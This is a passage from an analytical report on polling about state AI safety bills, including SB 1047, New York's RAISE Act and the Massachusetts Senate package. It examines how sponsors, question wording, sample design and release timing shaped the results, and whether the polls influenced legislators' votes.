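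Both results can be accurate. When voters must choose one reason, AI loses to the economy almost every time, but when they rate each issue separately, they can call several major. CBS News (2026) reported that about nine in ten voters in its exit poll called the cost of living a major factor, and the same share said so of corruption. The 56 percent for data centers is substantial but modest by comparison. When voters had to pick a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

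In the case of data centers, majority opposition in a poll carried over to the ballot box. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) found that 65 percent of 1,000 American adults opposed local construction, including 52 percent of Republicans. Months later, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local contests, and 76 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose one in their own community.

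But those votes are weak evidence that a frontier AI safety bill would move voters too. A data center sits near people's homes and uses their town's water and electricity. When the researchers asked people to explain their views, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Caution also helped the opponents, because blocking a data center leaves a town as it is. Robinson's findings suggest that a bill imposing new legal duties on AI companies would not have this advantage.

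There is better evidence that many voters had a general grievance against the industry. Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that the voters he heard felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

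### A soft percentage and a steady direction

A defender of the polls can accept most of this and still argue that the direction of opinion is solid. Concern about AI turns up in surveys with different sponsors, samples and wordings. AIPI, the three California universities and Carnegie all found that far more people wanted safety rules than opposed them. Worry about losing a job to AI also stayed steady in California, with 33 percent of workers concerned in a Public Policy Institute of California survey and 31 percent in Carnegie's survey a year later.

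Support for AI rules also doesn't seem to depend on knowing little about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in seven countries, measured agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale and found more support among people who knew more about AI. Political ideology had no clear effect. General support for regulation is a much weaker commitment than support for a particular bill, but most respondents probably already held that general opinion when they were polled on SB 1047.

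Polls on obscure subjects sometimes predict votes well too. A 2022 national survey found 79 percent support for banning foreign spending on ballot measures and candidate elections, and 86 percent of Maine's voters later approved such a ban, according to The Fulcrum, a news site that covers American democracy. Few people had followed the issue closely, but most seem to have known what they thought of foreign money in elections.

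AIPI's July poll fits this argument. Across the five questions in the table, the share of respondents who took a side ranged from 54 to 79 percent, but support for the bill among them stayed between 70 and 79 percent. Uncertainty reduced the number of supporters, but they still outnumbered opponents on every question.

The Chamber's poll question described the bill in one-sided, hostile terms, and respondents opposed it by 46 to 28 despite the public's general wish for safety rules. Part of the description was false, but a campaign against the bill could also use misleading advertisements. A legislator could therefore believe every favourable poll and still worry about what such a campaign would do.

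Sponsors could settle much of this by interviewing the same people twice, as in the surveys Converse used. A pollster could return to 1,000 respondents a month later and, without repeating the description, count how many remembered the bill and how many still supported it. The pollster could also start the first interview by asking about the most important issues facing the state, which would show how many of those supporters cared enough to vote on it.

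## Worked example: the New York and Massachusetts polls

Pollsters kept asking voters about frontier AI safety bills after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 Beacon Research reported 84 percent support for New York's RAISE Act, and in 2026 the MassINC Polling Group reported 75 percent support for similar rules in Massachusetts. Beacon described its poll in a short article, while MassINC published every question and answer, so readers can check the Massachusetts figure much more thoroughly.

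### Who paid for the New York poll, and what it asked

Matthew Shelter, the head of Beacon Research, announced the result on the political news site Empire Report on 9 June 2025, just before the legislature voted on the RAISE Act. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) put support at 84 percent and opposition at 8 percent. It also reported that 60 percent of voters thought the act would make families safer and 9 percent thought it would not.

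The article ends with the words "sponsored content", which normally means that someone paid the site to run it. Shelter named neither the sponsor nor a client for the poll. His biography mentions long-standing work for large labor unions and for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, whose votes the bill needed. Many legislators would have known and trusted him, which gives a reader more reason to want the client's name.

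Shelter also reported that Governor Kathy Hochul's job approval had risen to 54 percent, with 41 percent disapproving. He gave part of the credit to her agenda of safety, stability and economic fairness, and presented the RAISE Act as another popular measure she could help deliver. Her approval rating doesn't show whether voters like an AI bill, but Hochul would have to sign or veto the bill, and good news about herself might have made her more receptive to the rest of the article.

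Beacon interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May. Shelter did not explain where Beacon found them, how it weighted their answers or which languages it offered the poll in. He gave a "credibility interval" of ±3.5 points. Unlike a margin of error, this interval comes from a statistical model of how the respondents relate to the population, so its accuracy depends on that model, which Shelter did not describe.

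He did not publish the question either. In his summary, companies would have to test for catastrophic risks such as disruptions to the power grid before releasing a product and, if a test found a serious threat, add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. David Binder Research described SB 1047 in the same steps a year earlier, and YouGov reused Binder's wording. If Beacon borrowed it too, the 77, 78 and 84 percent in these polls all measure reactions to the same favorable description, but only the questionnaire could confirm this. Shelter's summary also leaves out written safety protocols and incident reports, two of the RAISE Act's main duties.

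Only 8 percent of Beacon's respondents took neither side, compared with 28 percent when three California universities asked about SB 1047. New Yorkers are unlikely to have known that much more about their own bill, so Beacon's question probably made it easy to choose a side. Shelter also reported that 64 percent of voters would be more likely to back a candidate who supported the bill and 4 percent less likely, but answers to that kind of question predict votes poorly.

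### Whether the New York subgroups add up

A reader can check a poll's subgroup figures without seeing the questionnaire, because the weighted average of the groups has to equal the overall result. It did for tech workers and everyone else in AIPI's July 2024 poll. The figures all come from one sample, so the margin of error can't explain a mismatch.

Shelter reported support of 97 percent among Black voters, 90 percent among white voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. If the sample contained only these three groups, at least 55 percent of it would have to be Hispanic for overall support to be 84 percent. The 2020 census counted 19.5 percent of New York's residents as Hispanic. Support has to be lower among people outside the three groups, most of whom are Asian or of more than one race, to explain the rest of the difference.

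| Group | Share of residents, 2020 census % | Support in Beacon's poll % | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 52.5 | 90 | 47.3 |
| Black, not Hispanic | 13.7 | 97 | 13.3 |
| Hispanic | 19.5 | 79 | 15.4 |
| Everyone else | 14.3 | not reported | 8.0 needed to reach 84 |

So about 56 percent (8.0/14.3) of everyone else would have to support the bill, though rounding in the published figures could put the true number anywhere from 50 to 63 percent. Support that low is possible, but it is at least 16 points below that of the least supportive group Shelter reported.

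Basing the test on residents also makes it lenient, because a larger share of Hispanic and Asian New Yorkers than of white ones are under 18 or not citizens. If registered voters are 62 percent white, 14 percent Black, 14 percent Hispanic and 10 percent everyone else, support in the last group would have to be about 36 percent. It is hard to see why it would be that low, since Asian American voters in the Massachusetts poll were slightly more enthusiastic about AI rules than voters in general.

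Beacon may have a good explanation. Perhaps many respondents declined to give their race and were also unsure about the bill. The race figures may come from a later question, as they did in Binder's 2024 memo on SB 1047. A typing error would also explain the figures.

The party figures come closer to 84 percent. Shelter reported 87 percent support among Democrats, 82 percent among Republicans and 71 percent among unaffiliated voters. Nearly half of New York's registered voters are Democrats, a little under a quarter are Republicans and about a quarter have no party, which gives an average of about 82. The average reaches 84 only if unaffiliated voters made up about 9 to 16 percent of the sample, which would be normal if Beacon asked people which party they leaned towards and counted leaners as members. The regional figures, 87 percent in New York City, 82 in the suburbs and 83 upstate, average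 about 84 with any realistic mix.

Another New York poll shows that an advocacy group can publish enough data for this test. In October 2025 the Siena Research Institute (2025) interviewed 1,010 registered voters for Invest in Our New York, which City & State (2025) described as a coalition campaigning for higher taxes on high earners. The poll was about taxes, and the release included full crosstabs. On the opening question, 36 percent of voters thought the state was on the right track, including 50 percent of Democrats, 16 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of everyone else. Weighting the three groups by their registration shares of 48, 23 and 29 percent gives an average of 35.8 percent, which rounds to Siena's overall figure.

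Someone who receives the Beacon poll should ask Shelter for:

- the name of the poll's client and of whoever paid for the article;
- the full questionnaire, in the order people answered it;
- the number of interviews in each racial group, and each group's share after weighting;
- whether "unaffiliated" means registered without a party or leaning towards none;
- which question the figures by race come from.

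Until Beacon supplies these, it is safe to conclude only that many more New Yorkers liked the description they read than disliked it, and legislators should not cite the 84 percent in a floor speech.

### The Massachusetts sample, sponsor and timing

The MassINC Polling Group, a nonpartisan firm in Boston, interviewed 1,264 registered voters between 23 June and 1 July 2026. Its *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) gives the wording and results of every question. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, paid for the poll and also sponsored the release event, according to MassINC's invitation, *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (2026).

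The sample is better than those in most polls on SB 1047. MassINC drew names from the state's voter file and reached people by live telephone call, text message and online survey. It interviewed extra Black, Latino and Asian American voters so that each group had at least 150 respondents, then weighted them back to their actual share of the electorate. The reported margin of ±3.7 points includes the precision lost through this weighting. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of ±2.8 points, so the design effect is about 1.8 and the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 700.

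State House News Service's *Voters Want Guardrails on Large AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed the rules in June, and traces the timing of the poll's release. MassINC first planned to present the results on 8 July. On 1 July, the last day of interviewing, it moved the event to 20 July, and nobody has reported why. Senate Democrats published their AI proposals on 16 July, so the results came out four days later and two days before the floor debate was due to begin. The Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

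A poll fits the definition of an advocacy poll if the company that paid for it has endorsed the rules being tested and can choose when the public sees the results. Unlike the California Chamber of Commerce, Anthropic wanted the bill to pass. But California's SB 53, already in force, has the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for incident reports and the same ceiling of $1 million per violation, so Anthropic already had to do most of what it tested with voters. Its request to be regulated is therefore weaker evidence that the poll was disinterested than it may seem.

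### What Massachusetts voters read

The main question described a proposal to make "the largest AI companies" assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Attorney General, with penalties for breaking the rules. It then listed the risks as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, large cyberattacks, and anything else that could cause mass casualties or at least $1 billion of damage. Fifty-one percent strongly supported the proposal, 24 percent somewhat supported it, 13 percent opposed it and 12 percent didn't know.

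This stem is fairer than Binder's or the Chamber's. Its phrase for the covered companies is close to the Senate's own term, "large frontier developers", and it contains no obvious exaggeration. But it gives no argument against the proposal, whereas AIPI gave opponents 55 words in July 2024.

The questions before it emphasize danger, and three in a row use the phrase "serious risks". The first asked respondents to choose between companies policing themselves and government overseeing firms whose models "create serious risks". The second asked which worried them more, that rules would slow useful innovation or that a lack of rules could create serious risks. The third asked how likely serious risks were "without regulations and legal safeguards", with biological weapons and cyberattacks as examples, and 82 percent called them likely. It is awkward to oppose regulation after giving that answer,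 much as the Chamber's jobs forecast made it awkward to support SB 1047.

MassINC checked how much respondents already knew, which AIPI's July 2024 poll did not. Only 13 percent had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the effort to write AI safety rules in Massachusetts, while 81 percent had heard little or nothing. So when the next question began "Based on what you know", most respondents knew little beyond what they had just read. The answers of the 13 percent, about 160 people, would be the most useful to a legislator, though the margin of error for a group that small is at least ±8 points.

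Voters agree that catastrophe is likely when a pollster describes it, but few bring it up themselves. An earlier open question gives a better idea of what was on their minds. MassINC asked the 65 percent who were more concerned than excited about AI what worried them most, and 32 percent of them named jobs and the economy. Fifteen percent named misuse and abuse of power, a category that included AI taking over. No category covered weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) had already found the same order of worries in its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which job loss was the most common fear in every state.

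### How the poll fits the bill

MassINC finished interviewing two weeks before the Senate text came out, so its poll cannot have tested that text. The poll question still matches the AI part of the Senate bill fairly well. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* lists safety frameworks, lawsuits by the Attorney General, and a commission to study further rules, including outside audits.

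That AI part belongs to a $575 million borrowing package, Senate bill 3178, which would also allow two-family homes on residential lots across the state and set age limits for fast e-bikes. Steve Koczela, MassINC's president, told State House News Service that the findings meant the package was popular. But respondents answered no questions about zoning or e-bikes, so the findings can only show that the AI part was popular.

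The poll also left out what became the most contentious idea, compulsory outside evaluation. On 23 July Senator Rush's amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), proposed a yearly audit by an outside firm, an independent evaluation of each developer's models at least every 120 days, and a public risk report updated at least every 180 days. None of the nine rules MassINC put to voters resembles these, so negotiators can't use the poll to gauge support for them. In August PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported that the two companies disagreed about a Massachusetts process for evaluating the safety of models.

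The House Ways and Means Committee had dropped AI safety language from its version of the package. A conference committee of both chambers was still negotiating in mid-November, and NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) gave its deadline as 5 January 2027.

MassINC asked a better question about state versus federal rules than either of the 2024 polls. Sixty-six percent wanted Massachusetts to take a leading role, and 21 percent wanted it to wait for the federal government. MassINC then asked those who wanted to wait what the state should do if the federal government did not act, and 43 percent of them wanted state rules. Adding them to the 66 percent (66 + 0.43 × 21) gives about 75 percent for state rules if Congress does nothing, and about 10 percent against. Dean Ball and AIPI found 47 to 34 on a similar question in California, but their question included the argument that many state laws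 would confuse companies.

### A figure that went wrong in the news

GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, named the poll's sponsor and correctly reported the 75 percent figure, but it wrongly reported that average support for the nine rules was 56 percent among all respondents. The 56 percent comes from *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, Koczela's (2026) slides for the release event, and is the average share of Republicans who *strongly* supported each rule. Among all voters, an average of 68 percent strongly supported each rule, and about 85 percent supported it strongly or somewhat. The mistake was easy to make because Koczela's note beside the chart calls the 56 percent "average support".

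GBH's opening sentence has a similar problem. It connects the 75 percent to a commission that would help regulate AI companies, but the question did not mention a commission. This error hurt the side that paid for the poll. Readers who see a poll in the news should find the topline before repeating a number.

### Why single provisions beat the whole bill

After the main question, MassINC asked about nine rules one at a time. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a one-page press summary, gives the total support for each. Reporting an urgent safety problem within 24 hours had the most support, at 90 percent, followed by protecting employees who report problems, at 88 percent. Fines of up to $1 million per violation had the least, at 77 percent, which was still more than the proposal as a whole received.

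The AI Policy Institute did the same in July 2024, when it asked about SB 1047 and then about eight of its elements. The table compares each poll's result for the whole bill with its average result for the individual provisions.

| Poll | What people judged | Support % | Oppose % | Unsure % | Support among those with an opinion % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | SB 1047 | 59 | 20 | 22 | 75 |
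| AIPI, July 2024 | Eight provisions, average | 65 | 9 | 25 | 87 |
| MassINC, 2026 | The proposal | 75 | 13 | 12 | 85 |
| MassINC, 2026 | Nine provisions, average | 85 | 7 | 7 | 92 |

Support is higher for the individual provisions than for the whole bill, but the more consistent difference is that opposition to the provisions is about half as high in both polls. One reason is that a single objection is enough to make someone oppose a bill. A voter who likes eight rules but hates the fines may oppose the bill, yet when asked about each provision separately, she opposes only the fines.

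Another reason is that poll questions usually mention a provision's benefits but not its drawbacks. Only 5 percent opposed MassINC's top item, which was reporting a problem within 24 hours "if people could soon be killed or seriously hurt". Another item was "Check whether safety steps are working", which people could not oppose without seeming to want safety steps that fail.

AIPI's gap has an extra cause, since its question on the whole bill included the opponents' arguments and its questions on the provisions did not. That difference can't be the full explanation, because MassINC left out opposing arguments in both places and still got a 10-point gap. Habit probably plays a part too, since many people settle into one answer when they work through a list of items on the same scale. MassINC's respondents had already supported the proposal, and then a second version that mentioned similar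 rules in New York and California, before answering nine such items. MassINC rotated the order of the items, which spreads this effect evenly across them but does not remove it.

The choice of provisions also affects the results. The least popular provisions in AIPI's poll were a new state division to oversee developers, at 53 percent, and a public cloud computing platform, at 54. MassINC asked separately about a fund that would give money to AI companies and research programs, and found 50 percent in favour and 31 percent against. The fund appears in the topline but not in the one-page summary. Including it would have made the range of support 50 to 90 percent instead of 77 to 90. Voters in both states liked duties on big companies much more than new state bodies or spending, so a sponsor who lists only duties will make support look higher.

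A list of provisions is still useful for ranking them. The Massachusetts results suggest that if legislators have to drop a provision, voters would miss the fines less than the 24-hour reports. But the results are poor evidence of how a bill with all nine rules would do against organised opposition.

### Other polls since 2024

Polls that asked voters about other state bills are hard to find. Carnegie's 2025 California survey asked about safety tests and plans while SB 53 was before the legislature, but did not ask about the bill itself. No poll on Illinois' SB 315 seems to have appeared. Capitol News Illinois reported that the state House passed that bill unanimously, and supporters have little reason to commission a poll on a bill with no opponents in the chamber.

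More polling money has gone into the fight over whether Washington should override state laws. Common Sense Media's May 2025 survey, run with the firm Echelon Insights, shows how far wording can move a result within one poll. In it, 59 percent of voters opposed including a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the federal budget bill, but 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 22-point difference is roughly what the sponsor gained by asking people to agree with its own slogan. To its credit, Common Sense Media published both numbers.

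In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, and the firm Public Policy Polling surveyed voters in Representative Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that a wide majority opposed her "efforts to weaken" laws on catastrophic AI risk. Trahan would surely dispute the word "weaken", so the first thing to check is whether the questionnaire used it too. Because the poll surveyed only one legislator's voters about her own position, it is a clear example of polling used to apply pressure.

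### Whether practice has improved

MassINC named its sponsor on the questionnaire, published the full wording and crosstabs, sampled from the voter file and reported a margin of error that accounts for weighting. No advocacy poll on SB 1047 did all of that. Beacon's article, by contrast, gave less information than the Chamber of Commerce eventually released about its 2024 poll.

The wording deserves less praise. The Massachusetts question stem was accurate, but it left out the opposing case that AIPI had included two years earlier, and neither Beacon nor MassINC reported working with a critic as AIPI did with Ball. Neither reported interviewing the same people twice, though academic pollsters do this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 people in the summer of 2026 who had also answered its spring survey, 93 percent of the earlier group, and published the design effect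 with the results.

MassINC interviewed 1,264 people, enough to test its wording at no extra cost. It could have given half of them the stem as it was and the other half the stem with an argument against the proposal. If the argument cut support from 75 to 65 percent, detecting that drop four times out of five would take about 590 people per version, or 1,180 in all, based on the formula used earlier and a design effect of 1.8.

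## Testing whether polls moved legislators

SB 1047 had majority support in every poll its supporters published, and it passed both chambers easily. This doesn't show whether the polls changed any votes, because legislators had other reasons to like the bill. The California Senate gave SB 1047 its biggest majority, 32 to 1, on 21 May 2024, while David Binder Research was still interviewing people for the first poll on the bill.

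### What would count as evidence

A poll moved a legislator if that legislator acted differently after seeing it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what a legislator would have done otherwise, so all the evidence is indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

The best test of whether a poll moved legislators is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly choose half the legislators, send them the poll results, and compare how the two halves vote. Lobbyists, party leaders and newspapers reach both halves about equally, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the poll.

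Without an experiment, the most useful evidence is a change of position. After a poll comes out, a member who abstained in committee might vote yes on the floor, or the bill's author might rewrite a provision that voters disliked. The timing alone is weak evidence, because many other things happen in the last weeks of a session. The evidence is stronger when the change matches the poll and goes against the other pressures on the legislator. If Senator Wiener had strengthened a provision that voters liked while AI companies were lobbying against it, a poll would be a plausible explanation.

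A public citation is weaker evidence of influence. A legislator who quotes a poll in an interview has evidently seen it, but politicians quote the polls that agree with them. Agreement between a poll and a vote is the weakest evidence, and most claims of influence rest on it alone. Sponsors choose when to publish. If they release polls mainly when a bill is already doing well, favourable polls and favourable votes will appear together even if no legislator reads the polls.

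### Sending legislators their own voters' opinions

New Mexico's legislature met in the summer of 2008 for a special session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

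This is the best evidence that polls can change votes, but unlike the statewide polls on SB 1047, the New Mexico survey sampled each of the state's 70 House districts. It reached about 150 people per district, for a margin of error of about ±8 points. A statewide sample of 1,000 Californians includes about 12 people from each of the 80 Assembly districts and 25 from each of the 40 Senate districts, with margins of ±28 and ±20 points. An Assembly member from Fresno who read that 65 percent of Californians supported SB 1047 learned almost nothing about opinion in Fresno. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) would have needed about 12,000 interviews to match the New Mexico sample in every Assembly district.

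The experiment was also small. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each half had at most 56. By the earlier formula for split-sample experiments, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. A study that small misses modest effects and tends to overestimate the effects it does detect.

Later analyses of the same data produced very different estimates. The political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment in 2014 to see whether legislators who received the results had influenced like-minded colleagues who hadn't. If they had, comparing the two halves would understate the effect. He concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large as the original estimate. Coppock withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2017) because a coding error had made all the legislators look equally close ideologically. His corrected best estimate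 was that receiving the results lowered a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by 25 percentage points, and that having like-minded colleagues who received them lowered it by 15 points. The 95 percent interval for the direct effect ran from a 62.5-point drop to a 17.5-point rise, and the interval for the indirect effect also included zero.

Coppock's correction does not overturn Butler and Nickerson's result, because that result came from comparing the two halves directly and did not depend on his model. But one vote in one legislature is weak evidence for a general rule about how lawmakers respond to polls.

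*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020), a much larger study, found far less effect. Kalla and Porter ran two field experiments, inviting 2,346 sitting legislators to open an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, built from a large academic survey, the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study. Despite extensive outreach, only 11 percent of the legislators in one experiment and 2.3 percent in the other opened it, so at most about 260 of the 2,346 saw the data. Those who looked were no better at judging their constituents' opinions than those who did not.

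Butler and Nickerson counted votes, while Kalla and Porter measured how accurately legislators perceived public opinion. A legislator might be swayed by a figure before a vote and forget it soon afterwards. The method of delivery may matter more. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators results about an upcoming decision, whereas Kalla and Porter asked them to visit a website. If delivery explains the difference in results, a poll is most likely to influence a vote when someone gives a member a single relevant number just before it. AIPI's polls came at the right time but had no district figures.

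In both studies, academics with no stake in the vote supplied the data. An advocacy group's poll could influence legislators less, because they know that the sponsor wrote the questions and could have withheld a bad result. It could also influence them more, because the sponsor employs people whose job is to get meetings with legislators. AIPI told its donors that it delivers results directly to senior policymakers, which would avoid the problem that made Kalla and Porter's dashboard fail.

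### What legislators already believe

A poll can inform only a legislator who is wrong or unsure about what voters want, and many are wrong. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 politicians to estimate their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislative politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies.

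Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional staff also misjudged constituents' opinions, and that staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information misjudged them more. So interest groups may shape what an office believes about voters without ever showing it a poll. If the same was true in Sacramento, members who had spent the summer meeting AI companies may have thought SB 1047 was less popular than it was, and AIPI's polls would have given them new information.

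*Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* describes a different mistake, social projection, in which politicians assume that voters share their preferences and so overestimate support for the policies they favour. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, an interview with the researcher Alex Furnas, the interviewer said that Furnas's newer work confirmed this bias but gave less support to the idea that politicians generally think the public is more conservative than it is.

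If most members overestimated voters' hostility to regulation, a favourable poll on SB 1047 could have moved many of them. If members mostly projected their own views onto voters, the bill's supporters already believed that the public was with them. The poll would then have surprised only the bill's opponents, who had the most reason to distrust a poll paid for by the other side.

The politicians Broockman and Skovron studied were also judging opinion on established issues. Few voters had a settled opinion on SB 1047 for legislators to misjudge, since most respondents learned about the bill from the pollster. A legislator who dismissed AIPI's 65 percent figure because nobody in the district had mentioned the bill may have understood the district correctly.

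### Five votes on SB 1047

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) gives the result of a Senate committee vote held two days before Binder began interviewing. Open States also recorded the June vote in the Assembly's privacy committee. The table adds the three floor votes.

| Date in 2024 | Body | Yes | No | Not voting | State of the polling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senate committee | 5 | 0 | 2 | No poll on the bill |
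| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 | Binder still interviewing |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 | 3 | Binder finished, 77% support |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 | AIPI at 59%, 65% and 70%; Chamber at 28% |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 1 | Same as the day before |

Accounts of the Assembly vote differ because some reporters wrote before it was final. The American Prospect gave an initial count of 41 to 9, with at least two Republicans in favour, and said the full tally would come that night. Members can also change their votes afterwards. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for that day records that the Assembly let one member change an "Aye" on another bill to "Not Voting".

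Forty-one is also the minimum a bill needs to pass, because California requires a majority of all 80 Assembly seats. Fourteen more members voted after the initial count. If nobody changed sides, seven of them voted for the bill and seven against. These were the members most likely to have been undecided, although some may have been out of the room. If polls showing a large majority for the bill had won over undecided members, one would expect more than half of the fourteen to have voted for it.

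Senate support for the bill fell by two votes between May and August, while opposition became much more open. In May, eight of the 40 senators withheld support, one by voting no and seven by not voting. In August ten did, nine of them by voting no. An abstention hurts the bill as much as a "no" because the bill needs a majority of all the seats. The rise from one "no" vote to nine is therefore weak evidence that the four favourable polls supporters had published by August backfired.

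The committee votes suggest that the abstentions came mostly from Republicans. In the Senate committee, all five Democrats voted yes and neither Republican voted. None of the three Republicans on the Assembly committee voted either. Republicans held about a fifth of the Senate's seats that year, roughly the share that withheld support in May. If most of those who withheld support were Republicans, the polls failed to win over the members who were already unconvinced, although AIPI reported in early August that 57 percent of Republican voters supported the bill.

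The campaign against the bill also grew over the summer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time. On 15 August eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. According to The American Prospect, she had apparently never opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. By late August, members had more reason to vote no, regardless of the polls.

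Three other contested bills passed the Assembly on 28 August by 59 to 13, 59 to 11 and 54 to 18. By that rough comparison, SB 1047 drew an ordinary number of votes against (16) but unusually few in favour (48). Of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning, 13 did not vote on SB 1047, compared with five to seven on each of the other bills. Three bills are a small sample, and members miss votes for mundane reasons, but SB 1047 seems to have made more members hesitate than bills with a similar number of opponents. A poll meant to reassure nervous members would have had to sway the ones who hesitated.

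SB 1047 also passed with seven votes to spare in the Assembly and nine in the Senate, so the polls could have been responsible for its passage only if they won over at least eight Assembly members or ten senators. Winning over ten senators was nearly impossible, because 32 had voted yes before the first poll was finished. At most, the polls kept some of those senators from withdrawing their support.

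### The August amendments

The amendments Wiener made to the bill on 15 August are a better test than the floor votes. AIPI had polled on several of the disputed provisions on 4 and 5 August, while the changes were still proposals, and in its release it called on policymakers to leave the bill alone. Its director, Daniel Colson, asked them to heed the mandate for the version that tech companies "haven't gotten their hands on".

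| Question in the AI Policy Institute's early-August poll | Majority % | Minority % | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove the Frontier Model Division | Keep, 56 | Remove, 16 | Removed it, but kept the Board of Frontier Models |
| Enforce before any harm or only after a catastrophe | Before, 69 | After, 17 | Allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Broad or narrow whistleblower protections | Broad, 69 | Narrow, 17 | Covered contractors only if they worked on critical risks |
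| Redactions in published safety protocols | Forbid, 51 | Allow, 25 | Allowed them |
| Leave the bill as it is or make it less strict | Leave it, 55 | Less strict, 23 | Made it less strict |

The final bill did not completely match the majority's answer on any question. It matched the minority's position on the Division, redactions and the bill's overall strictness, and came close to it on enforcement. The American Prospect reported that a lawsuit would also require the developer to have ignored its safety plan or had a plan that fell short of industry best practice.

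If Wiener had followed the poll, he would have resisted these changes. There is fairly good evidence that he responded to Anthropic instead. Brookings reported that Anthropic had asked for the limit on penalties. After the amendments addressed many of its worries, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". This helped Wiener because Anthropic was a leading developer and others, including OpenAI and Google, opposed the bill. AIPI could offer him nothing comparable, since its respondents were already on his side and few of them would notice the change.

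Support for the bill among people with an opinion also barely changed between early August and September, when AIPI and Dean Ball described the amended, weaker version. The polls differed in population and wording too, but there is no sign that voters turned against Wiener over concessions they had told AIPI they opposed. A legislator can ignore a majority's view on a drafting detail at little political risk if the same people will support the bill either way.

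The choice of which provisions to cut fits the polls, but it is weak evidence that they influenced lawmakers. The two provisions with the smallest majorities, the ban on redactions (51 percent) and the Division (56 percent), disappeared entirely, while the two that 69 percent supported survived in part. A senator who had to give something up and wanted to offend as few voters as possible would have made the same choice. But there are six ways to pick two provisions out of four, so random cuts would match the polls one time in six. The bill's sponsors may also have cared least about the provisions that disappeared, and given them up without looking at a poll.

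The polls might also have prevented deeper cuts. According to AIPI, Anthropic wanted to limit enforcement to the aftermath of a catastrophe. The final bill did not include that limit, and it kept a board, outside audits and some protection for contractors. But Wiener and the bill's sponsors wanted those provisions anyway. An account from someone involved in the negotiations that a poll had saved a provision about to be cut would be needed to credit the polls, and none seems to have appeared.

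### Who quoted the polls

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, cited polling in August 2024, as legislators prepared to return from summer recess. She told KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session* that "This is polling at astronomical rates", that communities wanted protection from the risks of AI, and "so we're going to do it."

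Bauer-Kahan's "so" links the polls to what the legislature would do, which is more than most politicians admit. But she was discussing AI bills in general and did not name a poll. KQED followed her remark with a national Pew Research Center survey, in which 67 percent of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. She had also voted for SB 1047 in committee on 18 June, three weeks before AIPI's first poll on it. Her remark shows that a legislator who already supported AI regulation believed the public agreed with her, which social projection also predicts.

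Public support also did not guarantee that her own bills would pass. Her bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, one of the four AI bills she was pushing when she spoke, failed that session, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's bill to make AI companies label AI-generated content also failed, despite support from Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI.

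Wiener's office quoted AIPI's finding about tech workers, while Wiener dismissed the Chamber of Commerce's poll, saying it described a bill that did not exist. He would have supported SB 1047 with or without a poll. His use of the numbers shows that polls can help a bill's author answer the claim that the bill is unpopular.

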